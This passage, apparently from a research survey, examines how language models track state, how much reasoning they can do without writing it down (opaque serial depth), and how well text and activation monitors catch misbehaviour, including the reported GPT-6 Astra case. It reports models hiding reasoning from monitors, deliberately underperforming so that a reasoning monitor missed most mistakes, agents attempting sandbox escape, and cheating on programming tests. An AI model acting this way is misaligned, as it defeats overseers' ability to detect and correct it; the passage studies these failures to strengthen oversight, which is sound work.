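A monitor could also ask the model whether a file is locked, or train a probe to read the answer from its activations. Mouseli and Moayedi scored both methods by the probability that a locked file would rank above an unlocked one, so guessing would score 0.5. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B's answers scored 0.99 when nothing had toggled the file since the record last stated its condition, but 0.28 after an odd number of toggles. Linear probes' scores fell from about 0.9 to between 0.54 and 0.61. Both methods were therefore less reliable when the state had changed, which is when a monitor would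 need them most.

A monitor could miss a violation even with a correct readout. In the episodes without reasoning, 106 of Qwen3-8B's 112 violations on log files involved files that the record listed as locked and that nobody had toggled since. The model's answers about such files were almost always right, so a monitor relying on those answers would have predicted that the model would leave the files alone.

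These results come from two small models by the same developer on one very small task. Reasoning also reduced violations in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, but Mouseli and Moayedi did not repeat all the swaps at those sizes. Old notes might matter much more in long tasks where the software deletes or summarises earlier observations. Larger models might keep track of more toggles without writing anything down.

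### Earlier reasoning as a guide to rereading

Earlier reasoning can be more useful if the model has it before rereading a document, because a transformer cannot revise its activations for the document after it discovers what to look for. Zou and Tang (2026) tested this in *Trace as State* ("trace" means written reasoning), using documents with hundreds of thousands of tokens. In their method, the model first works on the problem as usual, then starts again with its earlier reasoning placed before the document.

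They motivate this with an argument about memory. Suppose a system reads a list of events once and must report the final state. If it knows the starting state in advance, it needs to store only the current state. If it learns the starting state at the end, it may have to store what the events would do to every possible start. With N possible states, the worst-case requirements are

log₂ N bits with the start first, and N log₂ N bits with the start last.

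For four locks, N is 16, so the figures are 4 and 64 bits. But the 64-bit worst case requires events that can change the states in arbitrary ways. If the only events are toggles, the system has to remember only which locks have changed, and 4 bits are enough in either order. A transformer also keeps vectors for the whole document and can go back to them. The argument is therefore a reason to try the method, but we can't use it to predict how much a particular task will benefit.

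Zou and Tang tested three large models, each with the reasoning from five earlier attempts. They put the same text either before or after the document, and the question always came last. One task, GraphWalks Parents, gives a long list of links in a network and asks which nodes lead to a given node. The share of completely correct answers was:

| | First attempt | Reasoning after the document | Reasoning before the document |
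|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro Preview | 29.2% | 43.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 60.8% | 71.0% | 96.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.4% | 83.2% | 100.0% |

Putting the reasoning first gave a better score in 26 of 27 comparisons across tasks, models and measures. The difference was often much smaller than in the table. On 20 questions about a long novel, it was one or two percentage points.

On the Parents task, DeepSeek scored 43.8% when given its old reasoning without the document, about the same as when the reasoning followed the document. The reasoning therefore contained useful information, but the model did far better when it could use that information while rereading the document. Putting only the question first gave 53.0%, and putting the earlier answers first gave 45.4%. Putting reasoning from unrelated problems first lowered the score to 14.2%, so the improvement did not come merely from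 having reasoning-like text at the start.

The old reasoning did not replace the document, and it was long, with up to 50,000 characters from each attempt. The experiment is better evidence that a partial summary can guide trace-based computation than that written reasoning contains a sufficient state.

Carrying reasoning forward may also make agents less safe. When Zou and Tang applied the method to coding agents, they saw more attempts to break out of the sandbox, the restricted environment where the agents ran. They suggest that the method may give more weight to risky ideas in the earlier reasoning, but they report no figures for this.

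### Agents that act only from a maintained state

The experiments so far left the full record in the prompt. *Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* removed it and gave the agent only the task instruction and a state maintained by an ordinary program. The agent, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, worked on household tasks, such as finding an object, heating it and putting it away, and on simulated science experiments. For each of ten kinds of task, a language model proposed state-updating programs, and a search kept those that preserved the agent's success rate with fewer tokens.

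The programs kept different information for different kinds of task. For a simple household task, the state included the agent's location, the object it was holding, the places it had searched and the stage it had reached. For a task about the lifespans of living things, it included each living thing's stage of development. For two of the ten kinds of task, the search found no compact state, and the program kept the last 40 steps instead.

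Across three runs of 254 test tasks, the agent succeeded 81.9% of the time with the maintained state and 80.2% with the full history, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The state cut the average input by up to 71% in the household tasks and 57% in the science tasks. Replacing the state with a similar number of tokens of recent history lowered success to 71.9%, so choosing what to keep mattered. On a longer navigation task, the state averaged 218 tokens, compared with 3,967 for the full history, and the difference in success was not statistically significant.

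Such a state is easier to audit in some ways. An auditor can read the program's rules and reproduce the state exactly by rerunning the program on a saved log. The auditor can also hide part of the state and observe the effect. In one kind of task, hiding the record of which objects were clean lowered the success rate from 73% to 4%, because the agent kept cleaning an object that was already clean.

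A reader could not have told from the agent's reasoning how much each part of the state mattered. Information about progress made up only 2.4% of the references to the state in the household tasks, but hiding it reduced success the most, by 36.1 points across the tasks whose states included it. Hiding the goal made no measurable difference, because the goal was also in the task instruction.

Many of the programs recognise events by matching phrases in the observations, so unusual wording could presumably leave the state wrong, and an auditor would need a separate log to find the error.

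The search also counted a state as sufficient if the agent succeeded about as often as before. Such a state might still omit information needed for goals the success score does not measure, such as avoiding unnecessary damage. An overseer who cares about those goals would have to test for them before discarding the history.

### Models trained to write out program state

Code world models are language models that write out a program's state themselves, in a fixed format. They train on execution records of Python programs, which list the variables' values after every line. To predict a program's result, the model writes each line in the order it would run, followed by the new values, until the program ends. Rahmani (2026), in *Debugging Code World Models*, found that one such model predicted the correct output for 85.0% of the short programs in one benchmark and 91.4% in another.

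Rahmani also tested the model on programs that repeatedly rearrange five variables, a task from Siems and colleagues. Its accuracy collapsed beyond 64 steps. The first mistake was usually that the model wrote a command that differed from the next one in the program, then correctly worked out its effect. When Rahmani supplied the right command at every step, the model was still 90% accurate after 128 steps.

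Writing the state down therefore worked well, but the model also had to keep track of its place in the program. The same difficulty may explain why Zhang and colleagues' GPT-2 models failed on long lists.

The model also had trouble with text strings. It correctly combined five operations in every test with numbers, lists and other kinds of data, but in only 25% of tests with strings. Rahmani attributes this to the tokenizer, which can divide the same characters into different tokens depending on the surrounding text. For example, the separator "-." is a single token on its own, but that token does not appear when the tokenizer divides "a-.-.b". A state can therefore be hard for the model to use even when it is written exactly in readable text.

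Writing every state also takes many tokens, and some programs ran out of space before they finished. But it lets an auditor run the real program alongside the model's text and find the first line where they differ. The auditor can then tell whether the model chose the wrong command or updated a variable incorrectly.

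## How much reasoning an architecture can do without writing it down

A code world model writes out its variables line by line because its developers trained it to. Another model might do the same work in its activations, leaving no written trace for an auditor to read. How much work it could do this way depends partly on its architecture, because a transformer can perform only a limited number of sequential steps before it has to output a token.

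### Why long reasoning has to pass through text

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) base their case for monitoring written reasoning on the limit to how many consecutive steps a transformer can compute without writing. Information in a transformer moves only up through the layers, so a result in the top layer can reach the bottom layer only if the model writes a token. If each layer performs one step, a model with 32 layers has to write down some intermediate result to do 33 steps that each depend on the one before. Korbak and colleagues therefore describe the text as the model's working memory.

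The limit guarantees that the text carries some of the information, but people may not be able to understand it. A model could use words as a private code, like the program that added 10 to every Catalan number. Korbak and colleagues expect models to use words in roughly their ordinary sense because they learn from human writing. Training could change how models use words, but the limit on steps holds for any weights.

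Models also often write out reasoning they could have done silently. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from the necessity of writing reasoning out. Both help a monitor, but a model might lose the propensity if its training rewards short reasoning or if it learns that someone is reading. Necessity is more robust, but it applies only to tasks that need many steps. Korbak and colleagues think many of the worst harms, such as sabotage or a model secretly copying itself elsewhere, would require careful planning, though they leave open whether all of them would.

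For example, moving a file that the record plainly lists as locked takes hardly any reasoning, so the argument does not imply that an agent would write about it first. Even on a hard task, the incriminating reasoning could be short enough to fit in the activations, leaving only harmless reasoning in the written text.

### Opaque serial depth

Applying the argument to a real model requires determining how long a chain of steps can be before it reaches text. Counting layers is crude, because an attention layer does more work than a simple multiplication and engineers disagree about what counts as a layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes a more precise measure. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path between points in a computation that people can read, such as the input and output tokens,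 without passing through another readable point.

One way to measure the length of a network's unwritten reasoning is to redraw the network as a circuit of simple gates. A gate can add or multiply two numbers, take the larger or smaller of them, or apply a function to a single number. Many circuits can compute the same function as the network, so the length is defined as the depth of the shallowest one of reasonable size. Without the size limit, an enormous table of answers could replace any network, and it would be shallow however much reasoning the network did.

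Nobody knows how to find the shallowest circuit for a large network, but any circuit that works gives an upper bound. Take a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output:

- In the first hidden layer, each unit multiplies the input by a weight and then sets negative results to zero. This takes 1 + 1 = 2 steps.
- In the second, each unit multiplies four numbers by weights at the same time (1), adds them in pairs (2) and sets negative results to zero (1), which makes 4.
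- The output multiplies four numbers by weights (1) and adds them in pairs (2), which makes 3.

The depth is at most 2 + 4 + 3 = 9. Adding n numbers in pairs, as in the associative scan for the lock, takes about log₂ n steps, so wide layers and long inputs add little depth.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues did the same calculation by hand for Google's Gemma 3 models, where T is the number of tokens in the context:

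| Model | Upper bound on depth | At the longest context |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

The largest model has about 27 times as many parameters as the smallest but only 2.6 times the depth. Doubling the context adds just 20 steps to the largest model's total. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also published a program that calculates a bound from a network's code in seconds. Its bounds for these models are about 28% higher than the hand-calculated ones, because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit.

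### How depth grows in other designs

The formulas for other architectures differ much more than the Gemma models do. Let L be the number of layers, D the number of activations that represent each token, and T the number of tokens. Some experimental models reason by feeding their final activations straight back in as the next input, without turning them into a token. Call each of these steps a hidden thought, and let H be the number of them. The last column leaves out constant factors and uses 32 layers, 4,096 activations, 32,768 tokens and 1,000 hidden thoughts:

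| Design | Depth grows in proportion to | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer with readable tokens | L(log T + log D) | 864 |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | 393,600 |
| Transformer with hidden thoughts | L × H × (log T + log D) | 864,000 |

In a transformer, every path ends at the next token. In a recurrent network, a path can also run forward from token to token inside the hidden state, so it can be as long as the text. In a model with hidden thoughts, the path returns to the first layer after every step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues find no bound in terms of these quantities for a model that can also save activations in a permanent memory and build on them in later conversations.

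State space models such as Mamba are shallower than their recurrent formula suggests, because a shallow circuit can compute the same output with a parallel scan, even if the software runs the updates one at a time. No such general method is known for ordinary recurrent networks.

### Redwood Research's rule for a readable step

All these figures depend on which steps count as readable, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave that to judgement. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives a specific rule, developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. A step counts as readable if the model learned in its initial training to produce material at that step that people can understand, such as text, code or images. The step does not count if the model has also gained outputs that people can't understand, or if its developers have retrained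 it to use ordinary tokens as a code for something else, such as its own activations.

Hidden thoughts fail the test because activations are not tokens. Invented tokens with no meaning in any human language also fail, as do blends of several tokens. The test also excludes a subtler design, in which a second network translates a model's activations into long passages of text and back between steps. The passages might look like English, but training would have shaped them to preserve the activations.

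Sheffield and colleagues also change the gates. Any function of two 32-bit numbers counts as one step, and the circuit can have up to 10²⁶ gates. For an ordinary transformer, Redwood Research gives the approximate formula

depth ≈ layers × (4⌈log₂ D⌉ + ⌈log₂ T⌉ + 17)

Gemma 3 1B has 26 layers, 1,152 activations per token and a context of 32,768 tokens, which gives a depth of 26 × (44 + 15 + 17) = 1,976. A detailed count gives 1,954, less than half of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' bound for the same model. Depth figures are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same gates.

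A developer can apply the rule before training a model, because the rule depends only on the architecture, the training method and the way the model will run. But it ignores much of what makes reasoning readable in practice. The measured depth stays the same if reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, garbles the written reasoning, or if a developer trains the model to do several written steps in a single pass. Models that draft a whole passage at once and revise it repeatedly count as shallow if only tokens pass between revisions, although Redwood Research suspects that their drafts would be harder to follow than ordinary reasoning.

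The measure can also overstate how much reasoning a model can do without writing it down. In the open model DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a repeated calculation on 16 numbers at a time adds about 12,200 steps across the network. The calculation has no trained parameters and could not hold a plan. Redwood Research acknowledges this as a flaw in the definition.

These errors are small compared with the differences the measure is meant to detect. Redwood Research found no open model that writes out its reasoning and has a depth above 17,000. It estimates that continuing to scale ordinary transformers would increase depth by about 22% a year. Switching to 1,000 hidden thoughts would multiply depth by 1,000.

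### Looping layers and carrying a state forward

Two kinds of model design are called recurrent, and they have very different effects on state tracking. One is the looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before it produces a token, a method also called recurrent depth. The other kind carries hidden activations from one token or thought to the next and lets the model keep updating them.

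Looping multiplies the hidden computation for each token. If a model runs its whole stack k times, Redwood Research counts k times the depth. A 60-layer stack run twice is about as deep as an ordinary 120-layer stack, so a looped model is not necessarily deeper than a conventional one. But looping makes it easier for developers to increase depth, because extra loops add no parameters.

If a state climbs through the layers as it is updated, as Mozer and colleagues argue, then looping the layers cannot maintain that state indefinitely. Suppose a model has eight layers, runs them four times for each token, and needs one layer for each update of a lock. After 32 updates, the lock's condition is at the top layer of the last loop. The next token starts at the bottom layer of the first loop, where that result is not available. More loops would only postpone the problem.

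The delay can be long if the model uses a scan. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction is a looped transformer, and each additional loop doubles the number of events it can track, so about 16 loops would be enough for 65,536 events. The limit is still fixed, and the model recomputes the answer from the record each time instead of updating a stored value.

A model with hidden thoughts can feed the lock's condition back into the bottom of the network after each update, just as a model that writes notes does. In principle, it could keep updating the condition for as long as it runs. A hidden thought could also carry far more information than a token. Gemma 3 1B chooses each token from 262,144 possibilities, which is 18 bits of information, while its 1,152 activations of 16 bits each occupy 18,432 bits. If someone rebuilt it to use hidden thoughts, each one could carry up to 1,024 times as much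 information as a token, and no one could read any of it without decoding.

Mamba and similar networks also carry a hidden state forward, but only within the same layer and with simple updates. They therefore have a lasting state but only moderately more depth than a transformer. Because lasting state and deep hidden reasoning can occur separately, an overseer can infer little about either from the word "recurrent".

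### The reports about GPT-6 Astra

This became a public dispute at the start of September 2026, when *The Information*, a technology publication, reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. According to *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026), the report relied on an anonymous source familiar with the model's development. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date".

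In *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, Kahn (2026) reports that Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. But several experts in the article were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared that if one company gained an advantage from a little looping, its competitors might use more, and eventually adopt models that wrote down very little.

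Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4", OpenAI's model from 2023. He did not deny that Astra uses looping, and other OpenAI researchers said the company had limited the looping to keep the reasoning legible. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki also co-wrote the 2025 paper with Korbak that asked developers to measure and report monitorability.

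If Pachocki's figure is right, Astra does not reason through hundreds of hidden thoughts, since that would have increased its depth hundreds of times. But Redwood Research considers an increase of two or three times possible, because OpenAI's models just before Astra may have been shallower than GPT-4. Even a doubling would be substantial, since it would take between three and four years at the rate ordinary transformers have been getting deeper. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's depth, so outsiders can't convert the comparison into a number.

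### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (3 September 2026) reports that Astra is substantially less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, the flagship model in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026). A second model tried to infer facts about Astra's behaviour from its written reasoning. The second model did worse than with GPT-5.6 Sol at most reasoning lengths, mainly because Astra wrote less and sometimes wrote almost nothing. In three of the test environments, the difference largely disappeared when Astra and Sol wrote similar amounts of reasoning.

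It remained in two others. One tested whether a patient's stated opinion affected Astra's answers to health questions. It did, but Astra's reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification. The multiple-choice hints in Macar and colleagues' experiments had a similar effect.

Astra can also do much more without written reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute estimated both models' time horizons on competition mathematics, meaning how long humans take on problems that the model solves half the time. Without written reasoning, the time horizon was 30.9 minutes for Astra and 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warned that Astra's estimate might be too high if the model had seen some of the problems in training.

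*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, an outside test on 37 sets of tasks, put Astra's time horizon without written reasoning at probably 15 to 40 minutes, compared with about 3 minutes for the earlier GPT-5.5. On one task that requires a chain of up to ten lookups, each depending on the last, GPT-5.5 scored 63% and Astra scored 100%. The overall estimate is rough because Astra solved almost everything in ten of the sets. To compensate, the researchers added ten hypothetical sets of much longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail them all, which lowered their main estimate from 2.5 hours to about 19 minutes.

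Astra also has more control over what it writes. OpenAI gave models problems along with instructions about their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words or using only lowercase letters. When the reasoning was between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction 60.9% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol managed this in 16.1% of cases, and the older GPT-5.5 in only 1.7%. In one example, the question asked which official had a certain nickname, and the model was told to think about anything except the question. Astra described sunlight on a desk and a ceramic mug in its reasoning, then gave the right name.

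That question required recalling a fact but little reasoning, so it doesn't contradict Korbak and colleagues' argument. The argument still holds in one of OpenAI's other tests but gives no protection in another, in which researchers told models to underperform on a test of dangerous knowledge and avoid detection. A monitor that read only the written reasoning caught nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's deliberate mistakes but less than 11% of Astra's. Getting a multiple-choice question wrong on purpose takes few steps, so a model may not need to write them down.

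In the other test, the models had to solve a hard mathematics problem secretly while working on software. OpenAI chose problems that Astra needed between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Astra could solve them, but a monitor that could see its reasoning and actions always noticed. OpenAI concluded that Astra probably can't hide long reasoning inside unrelated text. The test supports the necessity argument for tasks of this length, although a model that hid its work differently might have escaped this monitor.

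### What the architecture contributed

OpenAI says it is quite confident that architectural changes did not cause the increase in Astra's control over its reasoning. It found that control increased during reinforcement learning, and that the increase correlated with the ability to work without written reasoning. OpenAI does not say in this statement whether the architecture improved that ability. According to Gizmodo, Tomek Korbak, who now works at OpenAI, attributed the fall in monitorability to more intelligent models, not to changes in architecture.

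Redwood Research considers the cause unclear and thinks the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. The institute's time horizon rose more than eightfold while depth probably rose no more than two or three times, but this doesn't show that most of the improvement came from training, because the benefits of depth need not be proportional. In the formula that Merrill and Sabharwal fitted to small transformers, going from 12 layers to 24 increases the number of events a network can track from about 55 to 313. A direct test would train two models in the same way, one with loops and one without, and compare what they could do without writing out their reasoning. OpenAI has not reported such a comparison.

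Models can also do more hidden work with almost no extra depth. In the outside test of Astra, adding the numbers from 1 to 500 to the prompt raised its accuracy on competition mathematics by about 12 percentage points, though it still wrote no reasoning. The extra tokens give the network more places to calculate in parallel but make the longest path only slightly longer, so a cap on opaque serial depth would not prevent this.

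### Whether to avoid recurrent designs

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures so that people can still read a model's reasoning. Redwood Research adds that methods for decoding activations are not ready to replace reading, and expects them to work less well on models with deep hidden reasoning, which might follow several lines of thought at once or use concepts that people lack. Training that penalises visible signs of bad intentions would also be more dangerous in such a model, because it could hide an entire long plan, whereas an ordinary transformer would still have to write some of it down.

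Recurrence also has advantages. Looping can get more performance from a smaller model, which makes it cheaper to run, and hidden reasoning would save the tokens that models now use to write their reasoning out. Mozer and colleagues favor recurrence because they expect it to improve state tracking, and the experiments with recurrent networks mostly support this view. A network that tracks state reliably might even be easier to predict, if someone could decode the state.

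Better tracking does not require deep hidden reasoning. The extended version of DeltaNet learned to follow rearranged variables with linear updates, which a fairly shallow circuit can reproduce. Redwood Research regards the extra depth of DeltaNet designs as moderate and only somewhat concerning. A written state adds no opaque depth, because each new step starts from readable text. GPT-5.6 Luna did about as well with a written state as with its full history. A developer can therefore get much of the benefit of reliable tracking without hidden thoughts, but must use more tokens or accept a state that overseers have to decode. The case for much deeper hidden reasoning rests mainly on cost and capability, which may be enough to persuade a company under competitive pressure.

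## How well monitors work on text and on internal activations

A developer who chooses between readable reasoning and a hidden state also chooses what a monitor can examine. Most monitors today are language models that read another model's reasoning and actions and flag signs of trouble. Others use activations, either as probes or as models that describe the activations in words. Researchers have tested all three kinds, but their methods differ so much that few of the scores are directly comparable.

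### OpenAI's three kinds of test

Guan and colleagues at OpenAI built the broadest set of tests for monitors of written reasoning. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), a summary of their work, defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behaviour. A low score can therefore mean that the agent's reasoning is uninformative or that the monitor is too weak to understand it. The suite has 13 evaluations of three kinds:

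- Intervention tests change the prompt, for instance by adding a hint towards one answer. The monitor has to tell whether the change affected the model's answer.
- Process tests use problems with only a few possible solutions, which experts list in advance. The monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- Outcome-property tests concern something that researchers can check in the output, such as whether the model cheated on a programming task. The monitor has to predict it.

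*Monitorability as a Free Gift* (2026) gives the suite's main metric as

score = sensitivity × specificity

Sensitivity is the share of real cases the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of other cases it does not flag. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, because its specificity is 0. One that flags half of all cases at random scores 0.25, so low scores above zero are not evidence of skill.

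Intervention tests need a correction because a model might have given the hinted answer anyway. Suppose a model answers B in 20 of 100 runs without a hint and in 80 of 100 runs with one. The hint accounts for at least 60 of those 80 answers, or 75%, but which 60 is unknown. *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026) gives a formula that divides the share of those answers the monitor flags by the minimum share due to the hint, capped at 1. If the monitor flags 48 of the 80, its sensitivity is 0.60 / 0.75 = 0.80. If it also raises a false alarm in 10 of the 100 runs without a hint, its specificity is 0.90 and its score is 0.80 × 0.90 = 0.72.

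Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues at Google DeepMind took a simpler approach in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025). They had a language model rate reasoning for legibility (whether a person can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains everything a person would need to reach the same output). Several frontier models scored well on both. The ratings describe how models reason by default, and Emmons and colleagues say developers still need separate tests for models that try to evade a monitor.

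### What the suite found

In almost every setting, monitors that read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only actions and final outputs. Monitorability also rose when the agent reasoned for longer. Giving the monitor more time to think helped too, especially when it could see the agent's reasoning. The models did worst on Scruples, a sycophancy test, where monitorability was very low.

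Larger models can do more work in their activations for each token they write, so OpenAI expected them to be harder to monitor at equal capability. It trained a family of models whose initial training computation varied by up to about a hundredfold. A small model that reasoned for longer could often come close to the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, while being easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation this requires a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because OpenAI trained only one model of each size, and one of them was well off the trend.

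Follow-up questions also improved monitoring. After a model had answered, OpenAI asked it a question, such as whether it had used the hint, and gave the monitor both the new reasoning and the new answer. The benefit was smaller when the monitor saw only the new answer, so an overseer who questions a model seems to learn more from its reasoning than from its reply.

Reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce monitorability in the two training runs that OpenAI examined, though OpenAI warned that larger runs might reduce it. GPT-6 Astra scored lower nine months later, so the 2025 results may not hold for newer models.

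### Criticism of the tests

Outside researchers who worked with the released parts of the suite in 2026 considered it valuable but incomplete. They argued that only the outcome-property tests check for harmful behaviour. A model could mention every hint and list every theorem it used, and still reveal nothing about sabotage in its reasoning.

Few questions were usable in the intervention tests, because a question qualifies only if a hint changes the model's answers often enough to measure. Of 90 competition mathematics problems, only about a fifth to a quarter qualified for each of three models. Different problems qualified for different models, so two models' scores on the same test may come from different questions.

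Some labels in the outcome-property tests were unreliable. Some of the programming tasks are supposed to be impossible without cheating, because they limit the program to a small fraction of the length of a reference solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash met one 96-character limit honestly with a 93-character program, but the test counted this as cheating. Another task had a 20-character limit, which the model decided must be a mistake and changed. Under a stricter definition of cheating, the monitor's score on the length-limited tasks rose by about 17 percentage points.

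OpenAI had already conceded some of this in its summary, acknowledging that each test covers only one aspect of reasoning, that the tests may be unrealistic, and that models may recognise them as tests. It argues that tests of harmless behaviour will still work when models rarely misbehave, but leaves open how well those tests predict real failures. This does not answer the complaint about labels, which affects the tests that matter most for catching misconduct.

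High scores could also mislead if a model can change its reasoning in response to being monitored. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* found that none of 13 models followed instructions about its reasoning more than 15.4% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 2.7% of the time, compared with 61.9% for instructions about its answers. Astra has since scored much higher. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) found that the relationship between control and monitorability across 12 models depended on the instruction and the test, so greater control need not mean lower monitorability on every task.

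### Answers that activations reveal before the text does

A text monitor can also be late. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b at different points and tried to predict the final answer in three ways: training a probe on the activations so far, making the model answer immediately, and having another language model look for an answer in the text.

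On MMLU-Redux, whose multiple-choice questions mostly require recall, the first two methods were accurate from the start, well before the text monitor. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three started near chance and improved more gradually. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between the rates at which the probe and the monitor improved. For DeepSeek-R1, this gap was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so some gap remained on the harder questions.

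In one example, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what "New World Order" meant. The probe was more than 90% confident of the model's answer before the reasoning began, but the model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative. They also found signs of real deliberation. Changes of mind and sudden realisations were about twice as common per step when the probe was not confident throughout.

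*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* tested five smaller models before they had written any reasoning at all. The table shows how well a probe ranked future "yes" answers above future "no" answers, where guessing again scores 0.5:

| Task | Range across five models |
|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging social behaviour | 0.99–1.00 |
| Judging statements about sport | 0.81–0.96 |
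| Logical deduction | 0.69–0.88 |

Pushing the activations along the probe's direction often reversed the model's answer, more often than an equally large push in an unrelated direction did. After such a push, one model wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, which supported its new answer. The early signal can therefore affect the decision, and the written argument may then change to match that decision.

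Results differ for tasks that need a chain of steps. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested a probe on parity, the same calculation as working out whether a lock has changed. The probe's accuracy stayed at about 50%, no better than guessing, until the model had written its count for the last digit, then rose above 90%. On this task, there is little risk that a text monitor will miss an early hidden answer, because the model works the answer out as it writes.

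A probe may also succeed by detecting something other than a decision. If a model is about to write "Anna" while comparing several suspects, its activations must contain the information needed to produce that name, whether or not it will give Anna as its final answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, trained separate probes for the next candidate and the final answer. On artificial puzzles, just before Qwen3.5-4B named a wrong candidate, the probes identified that candidate 96.6% of the time (chance was 23.4%) and the final answer 22.1% of the time (chance was 18.6%).

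The order reversed when Qwen3-8B reasoned about MMLU questions, where the final answer was easier to read than the next candidate. That fits the results of Boppana and colleagues on similar questions. But Han and colleagues changed the model, the task and the type of probe together, so they could not tell which change caused the reversal. Before using a probe's reading of an agent's decision to stop the agent, developers would need to test on the agent's own task whether the probe detects the final decision or only the next candidate.

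### The case that unfaithfulness is overstated

Researchers call reasoning unfaithful when it does not reflect how the model reached its answer. *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, a 2024 forum post by the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, argues that the standard experiments instead test whether the answer depends on the written reasoning alone. A model could fail this test by working out the answer to an easy question at once, even if it then accurately described how it did so.

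The post compares experiments that corrupt a model's reasoning to a machine that takes over a person's voice. The machine makes the person say that everyone in France speaks Italian, then start a sentence about the language of Paris, and lets them choose only the last word. A person who says "French" is right, but the experiment would count them as unfaithful for ignoring their own argument.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, tested a related objection to experiments with hints. In their replication, at least 80% of the reasoning texts did not mention a hint that had changed the answer. They applied two other faithfulness tests to these texts, and for some models more than half passed. The hint could also affect the answer through reasoning that never mentioned it, as Macar and colleagues had found.

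Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many reasoning texts for each question. If a text leaves out the hint only because it is incomplete, other samples should sometimes mention it. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned it was close to 90% for gemma-3-4b and below 50% for the two other models. Sampling more texts hardly raised this chance when the hint was hidden in metadata or marked with black squares, so incompleteness does not explain all the omissions.

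What a monitor can detect also depends heavily on whether it is given the model's reasoning or only its final answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) found words acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning texts but only 28.6% of final answers. Keyword matches can overstate how often a model acknowledges relying on a hint, since it may mention the hint without using it.

These arguments are a good defence of reading the reasoning, but they protect the model's reputation more than they help a monitor. If the overseer needs to know about the hint, leaving it out causes the same missed warning whether the text is unfaithful or just incomplete. Sampling more texts might help, but only with the kinds of hint that models sometimes mention.

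### Probes for a model's picture of the world

An overseer could avoid the problem of omissions by reading facts from the activations. *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models* (2021) did this for stories about beakers whose contents change. Its probe inferred what a beaker held from the activations at the words that gave its starting contents. In the networks it studied, activations at early words could depend on later words, so they could reflect later changes. This isn't possible in a language model that reads from left to right, so a monitor has to use activations at words after the change.

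In 2025, Jiahai Feng, Stuart Russell and Jacob Steinhardt developed propositional probes, which extract facts from a language model's activations. Given "Greg is a nurse. Laura is a physicist", the probes detect the names and jobs, then match them to produce propositions such as "Greg works as a nurse". The probes were trained on simple templates but also worked on short stories and Spanish translations. They still produced the right facts when a malicious instruction or a hidden backdoor made the model answer wrongly, so a monitor could treat a mismatch between the probes' output and the model's answer as a warning.

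The text stated these facts, and they came from a fixed list of possibilities, so identifying them is easier than following changes. On the file-lock task, Mouseli and Moayedi's probes did little better than chance after an odd number of toggles. Tang and colleagues found no consistent record of the whole world in the final-token activations of Llama-3.1-70B, as in CodeLlama.

A state probe works only if the model computes the state before anyone asks about it. If the model gathers the relevant facts only when someone asks about a particular box, there is no complete list of the boxes' contents for a monitor to read beforehand. Questioning a copy of the model is not a reliable substitute, because a model's answers can be inconsistent with the commands it issues.

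### Putting activations into words

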